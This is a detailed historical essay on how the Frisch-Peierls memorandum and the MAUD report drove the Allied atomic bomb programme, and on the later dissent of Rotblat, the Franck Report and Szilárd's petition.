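Nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaves with fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls reasoned from theory that almost every collision would cause fission. The fission cross-section would then nearly equal the cross-section for collisions of all kinds, which a Paris group had measured at 10 to 11 barns for ordinary uranium. Mark Chadwick thinks this measurement probably influenced them. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends their choice as not unreasonable at the time.

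Better evidence had already been published, however. Merle Tuve in Washington had measured fission in ordinary uranium with fast neutrons, and his result implied about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. It had appeared in a 1939 paper by Bohr and John Wheeler that Frisch and Peierls knew, and Mark Chadwick finds it strange that they missed it. With 0.4 barns, the same calculation would have given a critical mass of more than nine tonnes, and they would have had much less reason to warn anyone. Tuve's figure was about three times too low, so they would have overestimated the critical mass instead of underestimating it.

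In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed judges Frisch and Peierls's analysis fundamentally sound despite the error. That seems right about the physics of the bomb, but it is too generous about the production schedule, since the plant they described would have needed about fifteen months, not six days, to produce one critical mass. They did tell the government that the critical size was the one uncertain point and that a larger value would make the bomb harder to build, and they proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 to settle the question.

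### No defence except a counter-threat

The non-technical part of the memorandum is about three pages long. In it Frisch and Peierls disclaimed any competence in strategy but set out a strategic argument. They wrote that no material or structure could resist the explosion, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Radioactive material would drift with the wind and might kill people several miles away. No shelter would be both effective and usable on a large scale.

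If Germany had such a bomb, Britain could not protect its people from it. The most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. But separating the uranium would take several months even in the best case, and a government that waited until it knew of a German bomb would have started too late. Frisch and Peierls concluded that Britain should begin production at once, whether or not it meant to attack anyone with the bomb. Reed sees this reasoning as anticipating mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if both can destroy the other.

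Frisch and Peierls also doubted whether Britain should ever drop the bomb, because they thought it could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians. They wrote that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They considered exploding one as a depth charge near a naval base, but expected flooding and radiation to kill many civilians there too. Their only other defensive proposal was for detection squads, who would drive into the contaminated area in lead-armoured cars and warn people away.

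The argument justifies having a bomb in reserve against a German one, but not using it on an enemy that has none. Frisch and Peierls did not discuss what Britain should do with its bomb if Germany turned out not to have one.

### What they knew about Germany

Frisch and Peierls wrote that they had no information that other scientists had thought of the idea. But all the relevant theory had been published, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They also thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realised what separating the isotopes would allow, so they wanted the memorandum kept secret. Even a rumour might set a German scientist thinking.

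The two statements are consistent because both describe possibilities, and Frisch and Peierls gave no probability for either. Einstein could at least report that Germany had stopped selling Czechoslovak uranium. The memorandum's case for urgency requires only that a German bomb was possible, that nothing could stop it, and that waiting for proof would take too long. Whether this justifies a weapons programme is a separate question.

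Frisch and Peierls suggested how the government might find out more. It could look for data on the uranium mines under German control and on recent German purchases of uranium abroad. It could also find out where Clusius was and what he was doing, since he would probably be in charge of any separation plant. But they warned that the plant need not be large enough to attract attention, so failing to find one would prove little.

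This warning depended partly on the mistake in the cross-section, which made the bomb look easier to build and a German programme look harder to rule out. A plant that had to produce only a few kilograms might be easy to hide, but producing enough for a real bomb took a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge, which would have been much harder to hide.

Heisenberg's report to Army Ordnance, written three months before the memorandum, already contained the idea that Frisch and Peierls hoped to keep from the Germans. But Germany was not building a plant to act on it.

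### The MAUD Committee

Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the Australian who headed their department. He sent it to Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the scientific survey of air warfare. In 1939 Tizard had put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. He asked George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, to form a group to investigate. Thomson had just given up his own attempt to produce a chain reaction in ordinary uranium because he thought it wasn't worth pursuing.

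The group first met on 10 April 1940 and became known as the MAUD Committee. The name came from a telegram in which Bohr mentioned Maud Ray, who had worked in his household. The British mistook the telegram for a coded message. Security rules barred Frisch and Peierls from membership because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants.

James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, soon saw that the memorandum's figure of 10 barns was much larger than Tuve's result, and that its estimate of the critical mass must therefore be too small. But he suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, since it was well under the physical size of the nucleus. He and Frisch set up experiments at Liverpool to measure the cross-section properly. By the summer of 1941 the committee considered 9 kg the most likely critical mass and 43 kg the pessimistic case. Both figures were at least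 fifteen times the memorandum's estimate, but the committee still thought a bomb was practicable.

The MAUD Committee (1941) stressed in its July report that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but it now concluded that about 25 lb of uranium-235 would make a bomb equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee recommended gaseous diffusion instead of thermal diffusion. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes through very fine gauze, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster.

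The committee's one piece of evidence about Germany was that the Germans had taken great trouble to obtain heavy water. It did not think this pointed to a bomb, since it considered heavy water useful only for processes unlikely to have immediate value in the war, though it said the Germans might have realised this by then. It added that its own approach would probably occur to any capable physicist. After fifteen months, the argument about Germany still rested mostly on what the Germans might think of.

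By this time the committee was also giving other reasons for building the bomb. Frisch and Peierls had wanted it as a counter-threat, whereas the committee expected it to lead to "decisive results in the war" and counted its effect on morale as an advantage. The committee's general statement did not repeat their doubt about killing civilians. The committee also argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would want to risk being without such a weapon. By that reasoning, Britain should build the bomb whether or not Germany was trying to.

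### From London to Roosevelt

American scientists had been in contact with the committee since the autumn of 1940, but their programme still concentrated on power. In July 1941 a draft of the MAUD report reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research. A few days earlier he had received a disappointing review of the uranium work from the National Academy of Sciences. The US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls the British report the most influential study of the bomb's feasibility. It attributes that influence to the report's concrete plan, which came from scientists whom Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt trusted. The same history says that British discussions of the report probably gave Soviet intelligence its first news of the bomb programme.

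Oliphant flew to the United States in late August, partly to find out why the Americans had not responded to the committee's findings. He discovered that Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the other members. Oliphant then told the American scientists to drop power plants and work only on the bomb. He also persuaded Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, and Lawrence pressed Conant and the physicist Arthur Compton.

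Thomson gave Conant the final report on 3 October, and on 9 October Bush took the matter to Roosevelt. According to Xconomy's *Milestones of Innovation 4*, Roosevelt seemed to take a crash programme for granted and turned at once to postwar control and the supply of uranium. He agreed to find the money, and two days later he wrote to Churchill, whose government had already approved its own bomb project, to suggest that the two countries coordinate their work.

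Roosevelt gave this approval before the American scientific review was complete. Bush had asked the Academy for another study, under Compton, partly to check the British results. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) delivered it on 6 November, when the United States was still not at war. It was the Academy's first report to focus on an explosion in uranium-235. Like the British, the Academy concluded that a bomb would work, though its estimates of the critical mass ranged from 2 to 100 kg.

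### Which document caused the bomb programme?

Popular accounts usually credit Einstein's letter with starting the American bomb project. Time writes that with his signature the Manhattan Project was born. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, because Roosevelt quickly set up the Uranium Committee and the work moved from research to development in 1941. The sequence is correct, but the letter does not explain the move to development. By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had provided a few thousand dollars for graphite and written a series of reports, but it had not persuaded Vannevar Bush that a bomb was worth attempting.

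The historian Alex Wellerstein takes nearly the opposite view. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), he argues that it is not clear much would have been different without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and something like the Uranium Committee might have appeared anyway. The push came from the MAUD Committee and Oliphant. He thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if American policy had stayed where it was in early 1941. Reed is more even-handed and calls the memorandum "just as impactful" as the letter.

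The best argument for the letter's importance concerns plutonium. The money that followed the letter paid for Fermi's measurements on graphite, part of the reactor research that eventually made it possible to produce plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. The MAUD Committee had left plutonium out of its plan for a bomb. Conant later named both the British conclusion about uranium-235 and Lawrence's proposal to use plutonium as influences on Washington's growing seriousness in 1941. But the letter had led to very little spending on reactors before the October decision, and Lawrence's proposal came from Berkeley, not from Einstein or Szilárd.

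The memorandum was not indispensable either, since someone else would probably have asked Frisch's question before long. James Chadwick and Rotblat were already studying the possibility of a bomb at Liverpool, though without a clear result, and the MAUD Committee believed that any capable physicist might take the same approach. But the first bombs were ready only in the last weeks of the war, so even a delay of several months could have changed whether anyone used them. The memorandum led directly to the committee whose report changed American policy, so it has a much stronger claim than the letter to have caused the programme.

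Wellerstein suggests that the American government encouraged the more famous story. In 1945 it slipped Einstein's letter into many early copies of Smyth's official account of the project. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, and if even he had thought a bomb necessary, the decision to build one was easier to defend.

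## The Franck Report, the Szilárd petition and Rotblat's resignation

By December 1944 the general who ran the Manhattan Project was convinced that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. Rotblat, who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left that month. In Chicago, scientists at the Met Lab worried about Germany until it surrendered in May 1945. Some of them then tried to stop the United States from dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, but a government committee had already recommended such an attack before their first report was ready.

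### Who heard that Germany had no bomb

The evidence came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far Germany had got toward a bomb. Its members reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had been a professor, in late November 1944, and his papers showed that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, wrote in his 1947 book *Alsos* that he told an army officer this was wonderful, because the Americans would not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

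General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, was himself convinced by the end of November or the start of December, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris under Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). Norris writes that Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working, but that Goudsmit probably talked when he got back. It is still unclear how many scientists heard it, and when.

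Two documents from Chicago suggest that the news reached few people there. In June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) told the government in *The Franck Report* that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German achievements "to the last day of the European war". The petition that Szilárd circulated in July says that Germany's defeat ended the danger. Neither document proves that the scientists hadn't heard the news, since they might have avoided writing down a military secret. But Franck's committee had no need to claim that their fear had lasted to the final day, so they probably meant it.

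### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat (1985) first explained his departure publicly in *Leaving the bomb project*, forty years after he left. He said he had omitted personal matters, though not because they were unimportant.

Rotblat describes a dinner in March 1944 in his passage on Los Alamos, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints as *Rotblat Account*. He was staying with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. Groves, a guest at the dinner, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that the Americans were betraying an ally. Bohr added to his unease by telling him to expect a nuclear arms race between East and West.

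Groves's remark did not cause Rotblat to resign. Norris points out that Rotblat stayed another eight months, and Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark was not what finally made him leave. His memory of the wording also shifted. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, he recalled Groves calling this one purpose of the project, a much less startling remark from an American general.

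Rotblat said the decisive reason for his resignation was Germany's failure to develop a bomb. Soon after he arrived, he concluded from the size of the American effort that Germany, with fewer resources and a war on its own territory, was unlikely to succeed. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he kept working because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. Then James Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he asked to leave.

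The date of that conversation is uncertain. Rotblat insisted to Sherwin that it took place in October 1944. This surprised Sherwin, since Alsos had not yet found its evidence, and Rotblat supposed that the intelligence services had known something earlier. The New York Review of Books says Chadwick passed on the Strasbourg findings themselves, which would have left Rotblat less than a month to arrange his departure before he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In either case, he learned more than most of his colleagues because Chadwick shared intelligence with him. Chadwick had once asked him whether the strange German constructions on the French coast could be meant for firing radioactive material at London, and Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough of it.

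### Why the others stayed

Many others at Los Alamos had also joined out of fear of Germany, and Rotblat asked them why they did not leave too. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and those who gave it thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to oppose its use only once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat regarded these scientists as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it was used.

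This is Rotblat's impression, and he had an interest in how those who stayed compared with him. Once he had asked to leave, he could not discuss the matter with anyone at Los Alamos, so he relied on conversations from before then and from long after the war. But the two main reasons he reports are believable, and neither depends on Germany. A physicist who wanted to see the bomb work, or to end the war with Japan, had as much reason to stay in January 1945 as in January 1944. When The Real News Network asked Ellsberg why the scientists did not quit, he said that they had no good answer and that they worked harder after Germany's surrender.

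### Did a threat of deportation silence him?

When Rotblat asked to leave, the security officers at Los Alamos showed James Chadwick a thick file describing him as a spy. According to the file, he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. He could show that the agents had recorded false dates and conversations, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true.

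Ellsberg has claimed that officials silenced Rotblat by threatening to deport him. Rotblat's own accounts, from 1985 and 1989, describe an order to keep quiet and a false accusation of spying, but no threat of deportation. The closest report is in The New York Review of Books, by a writer who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat shortly before he died. It says security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. Deportation would have been an odd threat, since he was asking to leave the country. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, which may explain the confusion.

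Ellsberg also argues that if Rotblat had told people they were not racing Germany, the scientists would have begun discussing the bomb's use about six months earlier and might have had much more influence. The timing supports this view, since no committee had yet recommended dropping the bomb on Japan. But Rotblat had based most of his conclusion on the size of the American effort, which everyone at Los Alamos could see, and nobody else resigned over it. By Rotblat's own account, the news would not have swayed the colleagues who wanted to see the test.

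Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown doubts that conscience was his only reason for leaving. As Wellerstein summarises Brown's argument, Rotblat was pushed out. He had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves disliked having people on the project who might take its secrets to other countries after the war. Several French scientists working in Canada wanted to go home and see Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist, and this caused a row between the American and British governments. Chadwick could make his own position easier by having only British citizens on his team.

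But Wellerstein dates the row to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October or November, the row may have made officials readier to release him, but it can't have been why he asked. According to *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025), Chadwick had his own reasons to want Rotblat back in Liverpool and saw "very obvious advantages" in his experience with cyclotrons. Brown now calls the departure far more complicated than the 1985 account but "no less noble". That seems fair. Rotblat gave a consistent reason in several interviews, and the other pressures explain why he could leave. An American at Los Alamos had no foreign laboratory to return to and no head of mission to negotiate for him.

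### The Franck Report

The Interim Committee, a small group under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, advised President Truman on the atomic bomb. On 1 June 1945 it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The next day Arthur Compton, who headed the Met Lab and sat on the committee's Scientific Panel, briefed his staff on the committee's work, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Met Lab scientists then formed their own committee, chaired by James Franck, on the political and social problems of atomic energy.

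The committee's other members were Szilárd, the physicists Donald Hughes and Joyce Stearns, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, and the physician J. J. Nickson. Rabinowitch wrote most of the report and later credited Franck and Szilárd with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. Franck had helped introduce poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Ellsberg says Franck regretted this and had resolved to demand a voice in how governments used the science if he were ever in such a position again.

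Franck and his colleagues began by arguing that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for more than a few years. The basic facts of nuclear power were common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly as much as the Americans, and the French could catch up quickly. Soviet scientists had understood the subject in 1940 and could repeat the work within a few years, whatever the Americans concealed. The United States could not buy up all the uranium either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and, they thought, very likely had large deposits.

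The Franck Report argued that America could not stay safe by building more bombs than anyone else, because a larger stockpile does not prevent a surprise attack. An enemy could hide bombs in American cities and explode them all at once. The United States was especially vulnerable because so much of its industry and population lay in a few large cities. The report estimated that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton might destroy more than ten square miles of a city, and a country with ten tons of atomic explosive could devastate 500 square miles or more. Without an international agreement, the only protection it saw was to scatter American cities and factories until no 500 square miles were worth attacking, which it admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

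The committee predicted that the race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first showed that it had the bomb. It thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee's forecast for the American bomb was much less accurate. It wrote that "ten years hence" a bomb might have the effect of 20,000 tons of TNT, and Los Alamos tested one of roughly that power five weeks later. A later edited version, *The “Franck Report”* (1945), applies the figure to the present instead of ten years ahead.

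### The proposed demonstration

The committee made two different recommendations, depending on whether international control of nuclear weapons was possible.

If it was, everything depended on trust, and an attack on Japan without warning might destroy that trust. Other countries would not believe that the United States wanted to abolish such an indiscriminate weapon after building it in secret and suddenly using it. The committee proposed that the United States first explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. It could then tell the world that it had such a weapon and had chosen not to use it. The committee did not rule out using the bomb against Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

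The committee thought even a demonstration might be a mistake if international control was unlikely. Without it, an arms race would follow, and the United States should delay that race as long as possible to increase its lead. The committee expected that within five or six years new methods of making fissile material would give the country a substantial stockpile. Until then, other countries would join the race more slowly if they had to guess whether a bomb worked.

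Descriptions of the report as a moral protest tend to omit this second argument, which the committee said held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". The committee was advising the government how to avoid an arms race if it could, and how to stay ahead if it couldn't. It also acknowledged weaknesses in its case for waiting: Congress might not fund further work on a secret weapon, enough information might leak to start the race anyway, and continued secrecy might itself make other countries suspicious.

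The committee expected someone to ask why scientists who had started the project did not want to use the result. It answered that they had built the bomb so quickly because they feared that Germany could build one and would have no scruples about using it. In the next sentence, which Army censors inked out before the report's publication in 1946, the committee expressed the fear that unannounced use might lead other nations to see the United States as a "nascent Germany". Wellerstein deciphered the sentence from an original copy in a 2014 update to *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), though he is not quite certain of the word "nascent". He notes that the sentence had no security relevance.

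### The Scientific Panel's answer

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had ignored the many lives that using the bomb would probably save on balance. He also complained that it had ignored how, if the United States did not use the bomb in that war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

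Compton's first criticism was partly unfair. Franck and his colleagues did mention the American lives that a sudden attack might save, and argued that the loss of trust might outweigh them. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, since ordinary bombing had already burned most of its large cities. But they didn't estimate how many lives were at stake, which a secretary of war planning an invasion of Japan would have wanted to know.

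The Scientific Panel replied on 16 June. Its four members were Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Wittner (2025) reprints their recommendation in *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. They reported that some scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted whatever military use would best induce Japan to surrender. They placed themselves closer to the second group. They recognised an obligation to help save American lives and wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and therefore saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

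The Franck Report proposed a demonstration before the United Nations, mainly to build trust for an agreement on nuclear weapons, whereas the Panel judged a demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender. The two groups also disagreed directly about what would follow the war. The Panel was inclined to think that immediate military use would improve international prospects, because its members cared more about preventing war altogether than about eliminating one weapon, and the shock of an attack might help to prevent war.

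The Panel did share one of Franck's concerns. It recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work's progress before using the bomb, and inviting their suggestions on how to cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier decision to use the bomb without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It accepted the Panel's advice where it agreed with that decision, but reduced the advice about allies to a suggestion that Truman mention at his coming conference in Germany that the United States had a new kind of weapon.

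### Einstein's last letter to Roosevelt and the meeting with Byrnes

Szilárd had been trying to reach the president since the spring, and he again used Einstein's name. On 25 March 1945 Einstein signed a letter introducing him to Roosevelt. Einstein wrote that the secrecy rules kept him from knowing what Szilárd wanted to say, but he understood that Szilárd was worried about the lack of contact between the scientists doing the work and the cabinet members who made policy. In 1939 Einstein had asked Roosevelt to set up permanent contact of this kind.

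Wittner says Einstein helped Szilárd's mission to Roosevelt "with the goal of preventing the use of atomic bombs". That was Szilárd's goal, but Einstein probably didn't know it. The army had never cleared Einstein for the project, and Ellsberg thinks Szilárd would have risked his own clearance by telling him. Einstein's letter supporting the mission is therefore poor evidence of what he thought about attacking Japan.

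Szilárd wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning that using atomic bombs would probably start a race with the Soviet Union to produce them. Roosevelt died on 12 April without seeing it. Szilárd then approached Truman's office, which sent him to James Byrnes, a South Carolina politician who was about to become Secretary of State. He visited Byrnes on 28 May with Urey and Walter Bartky, a Met Lab administrator. Szilárd recalled that Byrnes thought that Congress would want to know what it had got for its money, and that a show of American power would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in eastern Europe. The second idea astonished Szilárd. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilárd's manner and his wish to take part in making policy had made a bad impression on him.

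According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman. He was Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, which four days later recommended using the bomb.

### Two drafts of a petition

After the Franck Report failed, Szilárd wrote a petition. He finished the first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (1945), on 3 July. In it he described atomic bombs as a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use them "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it.

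On 4 July Szilárd sent copies of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his covering letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he compared their position with that of Germans whom the world blamed for not protesting against the Nazis. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he explained that the petition rested on purely moral grounds. He wrote that there were arguments from expediency on both sides, but that they needed a thorough analysis of America's position after the war, which a short petition could not provide. He had signed such an analysis, the Franck Report, three weeks earlier.

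Teller refused to sign. He told Szilárd that no amount of protest would clear their consciences, and that he saw no chance of outlawing one particular weapon. He thought the best hope was to convince people that another war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to do it. He also thought scientists had no special right to decide how the bomb was used just because they had happened to develop it. This last view was close to the Scientific Panel's position and to the second complaint in Compton's note. Oppenheimer did not allow the petition to circulate at Los Alamos.

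Szilárd rewrote the petition to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first bomb test. It asks that the United States not use atomic bombs in the war unless it has published detailed surrender terms and Japan has refused them. Even then, it asks Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities involved before deciding whether to use the bombs. It concedes that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare".

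Descriptions of the petition often make it sound stronger or more specific than it was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says Szilárd originally pleaded against using the bomb at all costs, but the 3 July draft opposed its use only in the present phase of the war. Ellsberg remembers the final version as opposing use without a demonstration, but it does not mention a demonstration or ask the government to tell Japan that the bomb exists.

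The softer wording may also have made the petition easy to satisfy. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which promised that Japanese soldiers could go home and lead peaceful lives. Japan's government dismissed it two days later. An official could reasonably have claimed that the government had done most of what the petition asked, though a signer could object that the terms lacked detail, especially about the emperor, and that Truman still had to weigh the moral question.

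### The seventy signers

Seventy people, including Szilárd, signed the final version of the petition. The Nuclear Museum reports another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, which presumably explains Ellsberg's figure of more than a hundred. Twenty of the Chicago signers were junior scientists or research assistants, and about a dozen worked in biology or health rather than on reactors or chemistry. Only Szilárd and Nickson signed from Franck's seven-member committee.

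Of the people behind the 1939 letter, Szilárd and Wigner signed the petition, Teller refused, and Einstein, who was outside the project, could not be asked to sign.

Army files contain two later lists of the signers, probably from late 1945 and late 1946. They sort the names into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date a signer's employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition and its signatures online, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers. The lists show that someone was keeping track of the signers, but not what happened to anyone as a result.

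Groves was already worried about Szilárd. According to *On July 4, 1945*, an article on an antiwar website, the FBI was following Szilárd, and on the day Szilárd sent out his covering letters, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser asking how to combat him and his colleagues.

### How the petition failed to reach Truman

Accounts differ on whether Byrnes or Groves stopped Szilárd's appeal, partly because they refer to different documents. Byrnes blocked the memorandum in May but had no part in handling the July petition, which Groves insisted should go through official channels.

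According to the covering papers, Szilárd gave the petition to Compton, who sent it on 24 July to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the project's plants. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the same day the War Department issued the order to bomb Japan as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office. Officials there decided not to forward it, on the grounds that the government had already settled the question and that Truman was still abroad.

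Groves held the petition for a week, and Stimson's staff then failed to pass it on, so neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. The delay may not have mattered much. Even if Nichols had sent the petition straight to Truman, it would have arrived after he had approved the attack, and the Potsdam Declaration appeared to provide most of what it asked for.

### The Met Lab poll

On 12 July, while Szilárd was collecting signatures, the Met Lab's new director, Farrington Daniels, asked scientists to choose among five ways of using the bomb, and 150 replied. He and Compton published the results in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1948.

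| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a quick surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
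| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The largest group chose a "military demonstration in Japan", which the poll did not define. A scientist could have taken it to mean an explosion over an empty area or a naval base, with few deaths, or one bomb on a city followed by a pause. In its summary of the Scientific Panel's recommendation, Atomic Archive also uses "military demonstration" to mean direct military use.

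The votes support nearly opposite conclusions depending on how the phrase is read. If it meant an attack, 61 per cent accepted immediate military use of some kind. If it meant a display that killed few people, 83 per cent wanted a demonstration before a full attack or instead of one. Compton, who had just endorsed direct military use, told Nichols that the most popular option matched his own preference. Szilárd's supporters had at least as much reason to claim the 69 people who chose it, since it promised Japan a new chance to surrender.

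Only 15 per cent of the poll's respondents chose the military's preferred approach without conditions, and only 13 per cent opposed any military use in the war. Most wanted a more cautious approach than the Interim Committee had recommended, but the poll gives no sign that the laboratory was united against the bomb.

### Why the scientists could not steer the project

The Chicago scientists treated the German threat as the reason for the bomb. In the petition they recalled fearing that the United States might suffer an atomic attack and that its only defence might be to counterattack with the same weapons. Frisch and Peierls had argued much the same in 1940. By that reasoning, the case for using the bomb ended when Germany was defeated. The government had never accepted such a limit. The MAUD Committee had already recommended the bomb in 1941 as a way to win the war, and in 1945 the war against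 Japan was still going on.

Many scientists changed their aims along with the government. Rotblat told the National Security Archive that the purpose of the work shifted from deterring Hitler to ending the war quickly, especially once people knew how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners. He believed that even Oppenheimer's aims had changed in this way. The change was gradual, and nobody in Chicago or Los Alamos had to be persuaded all at once that a project begun against Germany should continue against Japan.

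Secrecy made it harder for dissenting scientists to find each other or to argue well. Rotblat could not give his reasons for resigning, and Szilárd could not tell Einstein what his letter was for. Franck and his colleagues made their case without knowing how powerful the bomb was. They also did not know that Japanese officials were discussing ending the war if the emperor could stay, a fact Ellsberg considers crucial. According to Ellsberg, Rabinowitch proposed in writing that the scientists break the rules by telling the press and public that the United States was about to use an enormous new weapon, without revealing how it worked. Nothing came of the proposal. Rabinowitch later compared the experience to living behind a soundproof wall, where one could write or travel to Washington and never get a reaction.

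None of the protesters had an official role in the decision. Everything they wrote had to pass through Compton, who disagreed with them, or Groves, who was having Szilárd watched. But an official role might not have changed the outcome, since the four scientists who had one recommended using the bomb. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems it raised. Franck and colleagues had said much the same in the Franck Report's first paragraph, but concluded that they had a duty to speak anyway.

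The protesters also had little to bargain with. In 1939 and 1940 the government had depended on physicists even to know that a bomb might be possible. By June 1945 the Met Lab had done most of its work, the plants at Oak Ridge and in Washington State were producing the material, and Los Alamos was preparing the test. If all seventy of the petition's signers had resigned in July, the bombs would probably have been ready on the same day. A similar number of resignations at Los Alamos in late 1944, when the design of the plutonium bomb was still in trouble, might have caused a real delay, but Rotblat was the only scientist there who resigned in protest.

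## What the scientists later said about their part

Of the physicists behind the warnings of 1939 and 1940, only Einstein is known to have called his warning a mistake, and he brought up the German danger in the same sentence. Szilárd, Frisch and Peierls were unhappy about how the American government used the bomb, or about how little say the scientists had, but they still defended their warnings. Wigner wished the government had acted on the warnings sooner.

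### Einstein in Newsweek and Kaizō

In the first months after Hiroshima, Einstein talked more about the future than about his letter. He told the Atlantic Monthly in November 1945 that the release of atomic energy had only made an old problem more urgent. In the same interview, excerpted by Today in Science History, he guessed that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the people on earth. His remedy was a world government, which Time reported he wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found and give all their military strength, along with the secret of the bomb.

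Meanwhile, the press was portraying Einstein as the bomb's inventor. According to Popular Science's *Einstein’s letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction*, Time put him on its cover in 1946 in front of a mushroom cloud labelled with his equation E=mc², and Newsweek called him the godfather of the atomic age the next year. Newsweek also printed his best-known expression of regret, in March 1947. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes it, he said that if he had known the Germans would not succeed in producing an atomic bomb, he "would have never lifted a finger". CounterPunch's *Einstein’s Atomic Regrets* gives the phrase as "moved a finger" and credits the sentence to his 1950 book *Out of My Later Years*.

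Einstein's regret was conditional. He said he would not have acted had he known that the Germans would not "succeed". Nobody could have known this in August 1939, when the German army's nuclear section was two months old, so he was not admitting that he should have checked his facts. The word "succeed" suggests that in 1947 he still thought the Germans had tried to build a bomb and failed.

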